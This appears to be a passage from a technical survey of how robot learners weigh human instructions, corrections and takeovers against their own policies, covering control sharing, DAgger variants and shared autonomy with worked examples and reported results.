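For a robot that uses the softmax rule, multiplying by this teacher model gives the same result as adding a bonus of ln(0.9/0.05), about 2.9, to the Q-value of right. With the teacher model, the designer expresses trust as a probability that the teacher is correct, which may be easier to estimate than a bonus in units of reward. Najar and Chetouani report that a method that multiplied the two policies outperformed reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, although it learned from evaluative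 feedback, not instructions.

Decision biasing, as Najar and Chetouani use the term, changes only the action the robot takes. In its strictest form, the robot executes whatever action the teacher names and stores nothing about the instruction. It complies with probability 1, as it does with the joystick, but learns only from what happens next. If an instructed turn goes badly, the robot will avoid that turn once the teacher stops giving instructions.

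Control sharing and multiplication both gave 0.85, but they behave very differently when the robot has strong evidence of its own. Suppose the robot has found a locked door at the end of the right-hand corridor, and its Q-value for right has dropped from 1 to −3.

| How the instruction "right" enters | Compliance when right is worth 1 | Compliance when right is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.24 | 0.01 |
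| Reward bonus, before the robot has collected it | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Value bonus, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Value bonus, β = 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Control sharing, β = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Multiplying by the teacher model | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Executing the named action | 1 | 1 |
| Executed demonstration | 1 | 1 |

A robot with control sharing disobeys a sensible instruction about as often as one that leads to a locked door. A robot with a value bonus or a teacher model disobeys mostly when it has a reason to, which is closer to what people mean by refusing. The reason may still be wrong, for example if somebody has since unlocked the door.

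Designers are still experimenting with where human input enters the agent's decision. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that actively asks a person for advice and takes constraints on the policy directly from them. The paper presents this as a step beyond methods that supply shaping functions.

### Which entry point worked best

Knox and Stone compared four ways of adding human judgement to a learning agent: reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. Trainers pressed buttons to approve or disapprove while an agent practised, and a program fitted a model to predict their approval of any action in any state. This model took the place of H in the formulas above. The base agent learned with a version of SARSA.

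The experiments used two standard simulated tasks. In mountain car, the agent must get a car up a hill as quickly as possible and loses a point for every step it takes. In cart pole, it moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gains a point for every step the pole stays up. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both the base agent alone and an agent that followed only the human model, in both total reward over the whole run and performance at the end.

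Action biasing and control sharing met all of these criteria on both tasks, and neither was clearly better than the other. Q augmentation also met them on cart pole but did significantly worse than those two. Reward shaping made no significant difference to the base agent on cart pole, even with the best β Knox and Stone tried. Action biasing and control sharing also worked over a wider range of β, which matters because a designer usually cannot try dozens of values on a real robot. Knox and Stone conclude that methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they interfered with the learning update.

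They explain that people propose reward shaping to guide exploration, but it does so only indirectly, by altering the quantity the agent is supposed to learn. Influencing the choice of action guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from what happens. This should hold for instructions too, since naming an action addresses the choice even more directly, but the experiment doesn't show it. The signals were approval and disapproval, the tasks were simple simulations, and one of the authors trained the human model for cart pole.

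Knox and Stone then let people step in at any time while the agent was learning. A fixed β works badly here because the human model is reliable only where somebody has recently trained the agent. They therefore increased the model's influence in states and actions that had recently received training and slowly reduced it elsewhere. An instruction-following robot could use the same idea to give more weight to "right" at a junction where the teacher has recently been active than at one where nobody has given an instruction for a month.

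### Letting the more confident model decide

Constants such as β apply equally to every instruction. *Instructing a Reinforcement Learner* (2012) models occasional supervisory inputs as instructions within the learning process. In work by the same group, which Najar and Chetouani attribute to Pradyot and colleagues, the agent chooses case by case between its own policy and a model of the instructions. Najar and colleagues adopted this rule, arguing that executing every instruction would be satisfactory only if the teacher always sent the correct signal and the robot always interpreted it correctly.

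The rule measures the confidence of a policy by the gap between its most probable action and its second most probable:

$$\kappa = \max_a \pi(a) - \max_{b \neq a^*} \pi(b)$$

where a* is the most probable action. If the instruction model's κ is higher than the robot's own, the robot decides by the instruction model. Otherwise it decides by its own policy. At the junction, the robot's probabilities of 0.67 for left and 0.24 for right give κ = 0.42. If it has learned that the pointing gesture means right with probability 0.9, and each of the other actions with 0.05, the gesture's κ is 0.85 and the instruction wins. If the robot has seen the gesture only a few times and gives 0.5 to right, 0.3 to left and 0.2 to waiting, κ is 0.2. The robot then does whatever it would have done anyway.

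This handles a misunderstood gesture well, because a robot unsure what the teacher means does not act on a guess. It works badly when the robot is confidently wrong. Suppose months of quick trips have raised the Q-value of left to 5, but the lift broke this morning. The robot's own κ is still 0.96, so it ignores even a well-understood gesture, because κ measures how one-sided its habits are and not how well they fit the present situation.

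The switch is also abrupt. Only one model makes each decision, so a small change in either κ can take compliance from 0.9 to almost zero. Even so, Najar and colleagues report that their full system learned faster and needed fewer teaching signals, both in simulation and on a real robot. That system also includes the learned gestures and the memory for earlier instructions, so these results do not isolate the effect of the confidence rule.

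### Blending the teacher's action with the agent's

When actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, the robot can do something between what it prefers and what the teacher wants. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, compute the executed action as a weighted average:

$$a = k\,(a_{\text{agent}} + a_{\text{explore}}) + (1-k)\,a_{\text{teacher}}$$

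Here a_explore is a random variation that the agent adds to try things out, and k, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of autonomy. If the robot would steer 10 degrees to the left on its own and the teacher tells it to steer 30 degrees to the right, then with k = 0.25 and no random variation, it steers 20 degrees to the right.

At k = 0, the teacher's action goes straight to the motors, as in an executed demonstration, and at k = 1 the teacher has no influence on the movement. At values in between, the difference between advice and direct control is a matter of degree, and so is the robot's compliance.

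When the robot and the teacher want to pass an obstacle on different sides, averaging their actions with k = 0.5 can cause a collision, just as averaging led the cloned policy into the trolley. For choices that cannot be averaged, such as left or right at the junction, Rosenstein and Barto let k be the probability that the robot's own action is chosen. This is control sharing with β = 1 − k, so k = 0.2 gives the same 0.85 as before.

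They also let k divide up the learning. The agent has an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates how good each state is. After each step, the program changes the policy's parameters w by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,[\,k\,\delta\,a_{\text{explore}} + (1-k)(a_{\text{teacher}} - a_{\text{agent}})\,]\,\nabla_w \pi(s)$$

Here α is the step size, and δ is the amount by which the outcome exceeded the critic's expectation. The gradient at the end converts a change in the action into a change in the parameters. The first term makes a random variation more likely if it turned out well, and the second moves the policy towards the teacher's action.

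In the simplest case, the policy is one stored steering angle and the gradient is 1. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 2, and the robot has tried a variation of 4 degrees to the right. With k = 0.25, the first term is 0.25 × 2 × 4 = 2 and the second is 0.75 × 40 = 30, so the stored angle moves 3.2 degrees to the right. With k = 1, it moves only 0.8 degrees, entirely because of the robot's own experience.

Control of execution and control of learning therefore increase and decrease together in this design. Rosenstein and Barto saw that input from the supervisor can quickly undo what the agent has learned by trial and error, and they wanted to weaken that effect without weakening the operator's control over the robot. That would require one number to set how much the operator controls the robot and another to set how much the supervisor's input affects learning.

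In the main test, the agent steered a simulated ship to a goal across a water current. The teacher was a simple controller that always pointed the ship at the goal, which took 1,111 seconds, compared with about 537 for the best possible route. The program set k separately for each region, raising it as the agent visited more often and slowly lowering it where the agent rarely went. The ship reached the goal on its first attempt and got much faster over the first hundred. Another agent spent 1,000 runs under full supervision before learning by itself. It then improved faster but earned less in total, because it had gained nothing during those 1,000 runs.

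The same report describes a person using a mouse to help a simulated arm put a peg into one of several slots. After 5 to 10 attempts, the arm could propose movements, and the screen showed the operator where each would lead. In one case, the arm was heading for the wrong slot because it had no information about which one the operator wanted. The operator put it on course with a short push, and it finished alone. This brief direct control served as an instruction because it conveyed the operator's goal.

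Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, later tried the blend on a real arm with seven joints. The supervising controller moved the arm to its target along a straight line in joint angles, and the agent learned to reduce the effort. After 120 attempts, the arm used about 20 per cent less effort, though it took slightly longer, 4.34 seconds instead of 4.16. During the first 10 to 20 attempts, however, partial compliance with the controller worked worse than full compliance. The untrained agent's output was close to zero, so averaging it with the controller's commands slowed the arm and made it spend longer lifting its own weight.

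A related difficulty arises as the teacher's share shrinks. In *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019) reduced the teacher's weight by 6 per cent every four runs while an agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft. When the weight fell below 0.47, performance dropped sharply before recovering. Performance stayed much steadier when they trained a copy of the agent in advance for the next, smaller weight. For example, if the teacher steers 30 degrees right, the agent steers 10 degrees left, and each has a weight of one half, the vehicle steers 10 degrees right. If the teacher's weight falls to 0.47, the copy learns to steer about 7.7 degrees left, which keeps the result at 10. In these experiments, and in all of Rosenstein and Barto's except the peg task, the teacher was a program. A human teacher might change their own commands on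 noticing that the robot no longer follows them fully.

In Rosenstein and Barto's blend, the agent, the supervisor or a third party can control k. The agent can lower it when it needs help, the supervisor can set it to 0 when losing confidence in the agent, or a third party can adjust it. An agent that controls k can decline an instruction by raising it, but if the supervisor controls k, the supervisor decides how much freedom the agent has.

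### Advice that keeps working for a while

The methods so far apply an instruction to a single choice, but people who say "go right" usually expect the robot to keep going right for a while. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, modelled advice on a push to a moving object. When the teacher names a direction, the agent follows it immediately, even if its own policy would choose another, and continues until simulated friction returns it to that policy.

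The designer sets the friction in steps, multiplying the number of seconds the advice should last by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening suggests starting with a duration of 2 to 8 seconds. If the delivery robot takes two steps a second and advice should last 3 seconds, one "right" covers six steps.

The push from an instruction wears off, but the agent stores the advice for every state in which it followed it, and follows it again whenever it returns to one of those states. A newer instruction for the same state replaces the old one, so a teacher can correct a mistake. The agent's own experience never overrules the teacher, so compliance stays at 1 until the teacher gives a different instruction. The agent uses its own learned values only in states that no advice covers.

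Krening tested this in a small game in which the agent has to find an injured person and carry them to an exit while avoiding radiation. In simulation, with each piece of advice lasting five steps, the two words "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps with a reward of 102 from its first attempt. With four pieces of advice, it took a route away from the radiation and finished in 12 steps with a reward of 100. An ordinary learner would eventually have returned to the shorter route because its reward was slightly higher. Krening argues that following the teacher's slightly worse route is the right result when the purpose is to let people have a task done their way.

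Longer-lasting advice also had a drawback. When a simulated teacher gave advice at random moments, about a fifth of the time, an agent that followed each piece for five steps started better than one that followed it for one step, but ended up worse. It carried some directions over into states next to walls and kept bumping into them because no new advice happened to arrive there. Krening points out that a person watching would have corrected this at once.

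She then recruited 24 people, none of them experts in machine learning, and had each train two agents by voice. One agent followed spoken directions by the Newtonian method. The other used Policy Shaping, the established method of multiplying policies, and learned from spoken praise and criticism. Half the participants began with each agent, and they stopped when they were satisfied or no longer wanted to continue. They rated the Newtonian agent as less frustrating, clearer, quicker to use their input, better at doing what they wanted, and more intelligent. All these differences were statistically significant. The Newtonian agent also took less time to train on average and earned more reward, although people gave the two agents about the same amount of input.

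One agent received directions and the other received judgements, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent's obedience and how much from people being able to say what they wanted. Krening reports, without giving figures, that people became more frustrated and uncertain when the agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to disregard them. That is a reason to be wary of control sharing with people, even though it did well in Knox and Stone's simulations. A teacher who sees the robot turn left one time in seven after hearing "right" can't tell whether it misheard, chose at random or had a reason.

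### Policies that take the instruction as input

In all these systems, the designer writes a rule that combines the instruction with the agent's preferences. Chat assistants and many recent robot models contain no such rule. Their policy takes the instruction as input, along with the camera image or the conversation so far, and outputs action probabilities that already depend on it. This policy is written π(a | s, l), where l is the text of the instruction.

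Designers typically train a robot policy of this kind by behavioural cloning on demonstrations that carry a description, such as "put the blue parcel on the shelf". The method is the same as before, except that the description is now part of the policy's input. If 97 of 100 recordings labelled "right" at a given junction show a right turn, a policy that fits them well will turn right there with a probability of about 0.97 when given that instruction. Nobody chose this probability directly; it follows from what the operators did and how people labelled the recordings.

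Compliance can therefore be high in one situation and low in another, for reasons that are hard to see in advance. Suppose every recording from one junction shows a left turn with the label "left". A policy that ignores the instruction and always turns left there fits those recordings perfectly, so they don't train it to use the words. When somebody first says "right" at that junction, the policy may well turn left, depending on what it learned from other junctions. This resembles the case of the robot whose habits outweighed the teacher's gesture, except that this policy has no κ to inspect or β to raise.

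A designer can get an adjustable constant back by running the policy twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerating the difference. Image generators use this method under the name classifier-free guidance. It weights each action as follows, with w setting the strength, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s,l)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s,l)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

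Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 to turning right, turning left and waiting when it has no instruction, and 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 when the instruction is "right". With w = 1, the probability of turning right rises from 0.6 to about 0.88. The logarithm of the ratio between each action's probabilities with and without the instruction acts as the value bonus, but the policy has learned its size for each action. The method can only strengthen an effect that the instruction already has. If the instruction doesn't change the policy's probabilities, the ratio is 1 and w has no effect.

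Chat assistants also learn when to decline. Their training usually includes examples of declining certain requests and human judgements of how well the model did so. The probability that the model refuses then depends on the wording of the request. A company can add a separate program that blocks some outputs. Like the strictest form of decision biasing, this program acts only on the decision, but it prevents an output instead of forcing an action.

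### Why an instruction may fail

For robots, developers most readily measure the success rate, the share of instructions after which the robot completed the task. This differs from the compliance probability because success requires the robot to understand the instruction and be capable of carrying it out, as well as to attempt it. Suppose one robot understands 90 per cent of instructions, attempts 98 per cent of those and completes 70 per cent of its attempts. Its success rate is 62 per cent. Another robot that understands 65 per cent, attempts all of those and completes 95 per cent of its attempts has the same success rate. The first needs better physical skills and the second needs better language training. Higher compliance would not help either very much.

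How often an agent carries out an instruction depends on its mistakes in understanding as well as the designer's settings. If the robot with control sharing at β = 0.8 hears "right" correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise hears "left", it turns right with a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.85. Somebody standing in the corridor can't tell the extra left turns from the ones the robot makes by following its own policy.

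Simple tests can separate the causes of failure. If the parcels stay where they are and only the instruction changes, a robot that understands should reach for a different parcel. A robot that reaches for the right parcel and drops it has understood the instruction but lacks the skill, unless its hardware cannot do the task. An operator can check the hardware by driving the same arm through the task with a joystick. If the operator succeeds, the problem is in the policy.

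Refusal is harder to establish. Stopping is not enough evidence, since a robot may stop because its policy has no good action available. An assistant's own words are not conclusive either. A model that replies "I can't help with that" but completes the same task when the user rephrases the request was able to do it the first time.

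## Passing control back and forth during learning

A cloned policy makes mistakes in states that the teacher's demonstrations never reached, and more demonstrations will not reach them if the teacher always controls the robot. To learn what to do there, the robot has to act for itself for a while and get help when it makes mistakes. The methods for arranging this differ in who executes each action, who decides when control changes hands, and what the agent stores afterwards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups them into expert queries, requests by the robot and takeovers by a person. Each group makes a different compromise between covering many states, staying safe and limiting the expert's work.

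### The agent acts and the teacher labels

The best-known method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. Suppose the delivery robot is learning to put parcels on the shelf. In the first round, the teacher drives the arm, and a program trains a policy on the recording. In the second round, that policy drives the arm. For every state the arm visits, the teacher supplies the action they would have taken, and the program adds these pairs to the first recording and trains a new policy on all the data. Later rounds repeat this with the newest policy. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test, which need not be the last one.

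In the general form of the algorithm, teacher and agent share control while the arm moves. The policy that drives in round i is

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

where π* is the teacher's policy, π̂_i is the agent's latest one, and β_i is the probability that the arm executes the teacher's action at a given step. A designer might start at 1 and halve β each round, so that the teacher's action goes to the motors at every step in the first round, at half of them in the second and at a quarter in the third. This keeps a poor early policy from wandering into states that no later policy will visit. Ross and colleagues need the average of β to shrink towards zero over the rounds, and they report that the simplest schedule, which drops β to zero straight after the first round, often works best.

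The formula is the same as in control sharing, but the agent stores the teacher's action at every step, even when it executes its own. The teacher therefore gives up control of execution round by round but keeps full control of learning.

In return, the guarantee grows only linearly with the length of the task, where the bound for behavioural cloning grows with its square:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

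J, T and u mean the same as in the bounds for a cloned policy, so u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher then takes over. The last term does not grow with T. The new quantity, ε_N, is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states that the agent's successive policies visited.

This result requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and its proof assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks do not have. If the teacher cannot recover from a mistake, as when the arm has dropped a glass vase, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. ε_N can also be much larger than the error rate on the teacher's own runs, because the agent's mistakes take it to states where the right action is complicated. *Physical AI* similarly notes that the improved bounds depend on how low the error can get in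 the states visited.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. A planner can label any state, at any speed, without seeing what its advice would have done, and people are worse at this.

### Labelling a movement that someone else controls

When a car drifts to the left, a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to the right, feels the car respond and straightens up. A teacher who only labels actions while the policy drives sees the car continue to the left, so the teacher may raise the label from 10 degrees to 20 and then to 30. The agent then learns to steer much harder than the teacher would.

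Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people need feedback from the machine to control it well, and that with β at zero they get none. Mixing does not solve the problem, because when the car executes the teacher's action at only some steps, it seems to respond late, and drivers change how they steer to compensate. Switching between two controllers can even make a vehicle unstable when each would be stable alone. A larger β gives the teacher more authority and improves the labels, but it brings the method closer to plain behavioural cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a designer could find a good setting in advance, or that one always exists.

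Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested how much it matters who controls the robot during data collection. In human-centric sampling, the teacher controls the robot while it collects data. In robot-centric sampling, the robot acts and the teacher labels the data afterwards, as in DAgger with β at zero.

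Ten students who knew robotics but not these algorithms taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, in two rounds of 20, by watching the video at half speed and marking the right movement with a mouse. Policies trained on all 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labelled runs succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

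The two conditions differed in interface as well as driver, so some of the gap may come from the mouse and the video. A follow-up check suggests that labelling is hard in itself, even when people label their own movements. Five participants drove the arm through five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

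Laskey and colleagues also found that the benefit of letting the robot act during training depends on how flexible its policy is. In 100 random grid mazes with a perfect simulated teacher, robot-centric sampling clearly outperformed human-centric sampling when the policy was a linear classifier that could not represent the teacher's behavior. With deep decision trees, which could represent it, the two methods improved at the same rate. This is unsurprising, because a policy that matches the teacher almost everywhere rarely strays from the teacher's path and has less need to learn how to recover.

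They also constructed a case in which robot-centric sampling can fail forever. A robot makes three turns per run, and its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". The teacher wants a left at the first turn, then two more lefts if the robot is in the left branch or two rights if it is in the right branch. An attempted left at the first turn has a one-in-four chance of putting the robot in the right branch. "Always left" therefore makes two mistakes in a quarter of its runs, or 0.5 per run on average, while "always right" makes one mistake in every run.

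If the teacher drives, three runs in four consist of three lefts and the rest of a left and two rights, so with enough runs the robot settles on left. But suppose the teacher gives only one demonstration before the robot drives, and it is a left and two rights. The robot picks "always right" because that agrees with most of the labels. It then goes right in every run, the teacher labels every run left, right, right, and more data never changes the majority. With three starting demonstrations, the chance of this is one in 64, because all three must contain two rights.

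The result is compatible with the bound of Ross and colleagues, because their ε_N is measured on the states the robot visited. In the right-hand branch, "always right" disagrees with a third of the labels and "always left" with two-thirds, so the robot has found the best policy for the states where it spends its time. A policy that could tell the branches apart would avoid this failure. For the large neural networks now in use, this kind of failure is probably less of a concern than the quality of human labels.

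### Takeovers by the teacher

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), by Kelly and colleagues, still lets the robot drive during data collection but drops the blind labelling. The policy drives until the teacher judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The teacher then takes the controls, steers back to safety, and hands control back when ready. The agent trains only on the stretches the teacher drove, which are executed demonstrations that start from states the agent reached by its own driving.

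The test used a two-lane road with cars parked roughly every 30 metres, both in simulation and with a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. All the policies began with behavioural cloning on 10,000 recorded actions, followed by five more rounds of training that each added up to 2,000 actions. For standard DAgger, β began at 0.85 and fell by 15 per cent a round, so in the last round the car still executed the expert's action at about 44 per cent of the steps. In simulation, DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the expert's growing sense of lag. HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily. In its final round the expert supplied fewer actions than planned, because the policy rarely got into trouble.

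On the real car, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times in about a kilometre. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues note that there was too little driving to give these figures much statistical weight.

Takeovers also show where the policy is unreliable, without the expert being asked to mark those states. HG-DAgger trains several neural networks on the same task and uses their disagreement as a measure of doubt. It records the level of doubt each time the expert takes over, and the average over the last quarter of the takeovers becomes a threshold. When Kelly and colleagues started the simulated car in states above the threshold, it collided 12 times as often as in states below it, and left the road 20 times as often.

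HG-DAgger needs a teacher who watches constantly and reacts fast. Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where a person cannot spot and correct danger in time.

### What a takeover tells the learner

An agent that trains only on the stretches where the teacher is in control learns how to get out of trouble, but not necessarily how to avoid it. If the teacher takes over a car that has skidded towards the edge of a track, the teacher's steering shows the agent how to return to the middle. The agent could also learn from the timing of the takeover that the car should not have been near the edge.

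Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, use both kinds of information, and also the periods when the teacher does nothing. They assume that the teacher considers some set of states and actions good enough, leaves the agent alone while it stays in that set, and takes over as soon as it leaves. One run then yields three kinds of evidence. Suppose the robot drives for 100 steps, the teacher takes over, and the recovery lasts 20 steps. The designer might mark the robot's first 90 steps as good enough and its last 10 as bad. All 20 of the teacher's actions become examples to imitate, and the first few may also count as bad, because the teacher was choosing the best available action in a bad situation.

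The agent learns a cost C(s,a) for each action in each state and picks the action with the lowest cost. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer account of the same method, stress that this is not a Q-value in the usual sense, because the agent receives no reward. If the boundary between good enough and bad is at zero, the penalties during training are

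$$\max(0, C(s,a)), \qquad \max(0, -C(s,a)), \qquad \sum_{a'} \max(0, C(s,a) - C(s,a'))$$

The first penalty applies to good-enough pairs, the second to bad ones and the third to the teacher's own actions. If the agent went straight on just before a takeover and gives that move a cost of −0.3, the second penalty is 0.3, and training pushes the cost up. If the teacher then steered left, and the agent's costs are 0.5 for left, 0.2 for straight on and 0.9 for right, the third penalty is also 0.3, because the agent wrongly gives straight on a cost 0.3 lower than left.

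The first penalty only keeps the cost of a tolerated action below the threshold, so the agent can do the task in its own way rather than copy the teacher. If the teacher does not intervene, the action was acceptable but not necessarily the best one. The agent also needs little from the teacher. On a simulated and a real driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving.

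These assumptions are strong, however. If a teacher looks at a phone for ten seconds, the agent treats any bad driving in that time as approved. Reaction time also matters. At ten steps a second, a teacher who takes a second to react leaves ten bad steps before the takeover, and the designer has to guess how many steps to mark as bad. Marking too many punishes actions that were fine. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how interventions come about in *MILE*, so that the agent can learn from both their presence and their absence. They report that it can learn a policy from a handful of interventions, and tested it in simulations, on a real manipulation task and with human participants.

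A takeover seems to be better evidence that the robot was acting badly than that the human then acts well. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. Progress was slower just before a takeover than at other times, which fits the idea that the preceding actions were bad. But the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, judged by the total future reward that the best possible policy could still collect. The lower figure is barely above chance. Every participant's interventions were also less efficient than their full demonstrations, relative to the length of an optimal solution.

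One likely reason is that a person who takes over starts from an awkward position that somebody else created, while a demonstrator starts from a comfortable one. *Q-OIL* concludes that corrections should serve as soft guidance. For the parcel robot, this would mean giving the teacher's action a bonus or extra weight, as with the value bonuses for instructions, and letting later experience override it. Copying every corrective action exactly would include many that were worse than what the robot was about to do. However, the comparison looks at one action at a time, and a slightly worse action from the teacher may still be part of a better recovery.

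### Requests by the agent

The agent can also decide when it needs the teacher, so the teacher need not watch all the time. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes an agent that checks, before every action, whether the present state is familiar and whether its policy's confidence in the action is high enough. A state is unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest recorded state is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring recordings. Confidence can be low even in a familiar state, because similar recordings may show different actions. If the state is unfamiliar or confidence is too low, the agent stops and waits for a demonstration. The teacher names an action, the agent executes it, and the program adds it to the recordings.

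Both checks are necessary because a classifier trained on recordings that form a ring may be most confident in the middle, where it has no data.

The agent keeps observing while it waits. If the situation changes and it becomes confident again, it carries on without the teacher. Waiting like this only works where stopping is safe, which rules out the fast lane of a motorway. Chernova and Veloso tested their agent on a simulated motorway, but the simulator paused whenever the agent needed help.

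Chernova and Veloso's full method adds corrections, because an agent cannot ask for help when it is confidently wrong. When the teacher sees a wrong action, the teacher supplies the correct one, and the agent stores it for the state in which it made the mistake. Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing which states to demonstrate. All five began with the same 300 demonstrations, and the collision figures give the share of time that the trained agent spent touching another car.

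| Who chose what to demonstrate | Demonstrations used | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, guessing what the agent needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent, with several thresholds set from the data | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes after the event | 547 | 0% |
| Agent asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

The agent with adjustable thresholds was much better than the teacher at picking useful states, presumably because a person cannot see which situations look alike to the program, but only the teacher could eliminate the last collisions. An agent trained with corrections alone needed fewer demonstrations than one trained with both corrections and its own requests, but it crashed more during training, with 278 collisions against 188. In the combined method, the agent's requests produced 83 per cent of the demonstrations,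 mostly early on, while corrections made up 73 per cent of the last hundred. The study's only teacher was one of its authors, so these figures are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare.

The agent can also keep asking for demonstrations indefinitely when more than one action is correct. If a trolley blocks the corridor and the teacher sometimes passes it on the left and sometimes on the right, more demonstrations won't establish a single correct side. Chernova and Veloso extended the method to recognise such states and store both options.

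#### Asking within a budget

When each request interrupts someone, a few long interruptions may be better than many short ones. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures the supervisor's burden as the number of interventions multiplied by the sum of the time lost in switching and the number of actions the person takes each time. If switching takes 20 steps, four interventions of 5 actions each give a burden of 4 × (20 + 5) = 100, while one intervention of 20 actions gives a burden of 40, although the person performs 20 actions either way.

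Their method, ThriftyDAgger, has the robot request help when its state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several policies, trained on different samples of the data, disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for less. The risk test catches bottlenecks, such as fitting a ring over a peg, that remain difficult even after the robot has seen them many times. Earlier methods asked for help when they predicted a large difference between the robot's action and the human's. Hoque and colleagues object that such a difference is harmless while a gripper moves through empty space but serious when it is about to close on an object.

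The user sets only a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot asks when risk or novelty is higher than in 99 per cent of the states it has visited. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median. The gap between the two risk levels keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at another.

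Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. All the methods began with 30 demonstrations, and behavioural cloning received extra demonstrations to make up for having no interventions.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Human actions per training run | Successes without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | None | 24 of 100 |
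| SafeDAgger | Robot, on predicted disagreement | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot, the same but with longer interventions | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot, on novelty or risk | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less than once per run on average but kept them at the controls for longer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra human data. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, success fell to 49 of 100.

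The case for letting robots ask for help is stronger when one person supervises several, because that person can't watch each robot as closely. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the robot-initiated methods, they played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. The three robots together completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and ThriftyDAgger required fewer interventions and fewer human actions.

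A physical surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. Behavioural cloning from 25 demonstrations failed in all 15 attempts. After 1,500 further steps of training with interventions, HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts without help and ThriftyDAgger in 12. With a person available to intervene, both succeeded every time. Interventions fell from about 1.5 per successful run during training to 0.4 afterwards with either method, and with ThriftyDAgger the number of human actions per run fell from 15.2 to 1.5. The difference between either method and cloning is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of two successes in 15 between the two methods is too small to show which kind of switching is better.

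The question of when to ask for help also arises for robots that run large learned models. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), which studies models that take both images and language as input, finds that the timing of the expert's takeover strongly affects the quality of the data and how much the policy improves. Its method monitors the policy and uses the expert's feedback to adjust when the robot asks. If the robot asks too late, the expert has to recover from a bad position, and if it asks too early, the expert demonstrates something the robot could already do. Human takeovers have also grown in scale, and *Physical AI* describes a system called BC-Z that collected them across many tasks to teach robots to recover from errors.

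### Shared autonomy

In all these methods, either the person or the robot is in control at any one moment, even when the choice is random. In shared autonomy, the robot instead blends the operator's command with its own prediction of what the operator is trying to do. The formula is the same as Rosenstein and Barto's, except that the robot's share depends on how well it can predict the goal.

Suppose the arm faces a blue parcel 20 degrees to the left and a green one 20 degrees to the right, and the operator pushes the joystick 10 degrees to the right. If people who want the green parcel push like this 60 per cent of the time, and people who want the blue one 10 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives the green parcel a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. The robot might set its share of control, k, to the gap between the two probabilities, about 0.71. The robot alone would move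 20 degrees to the right, so the arm moves 0.71 × 20 + 0.29 × 10, or about 17 degrees to the right. An operator with a weak or unsteady hand therefore gets a nearly correct movement from an approximate command. If the guess is uncertain, k is small and the operator controls the arm almost alone.

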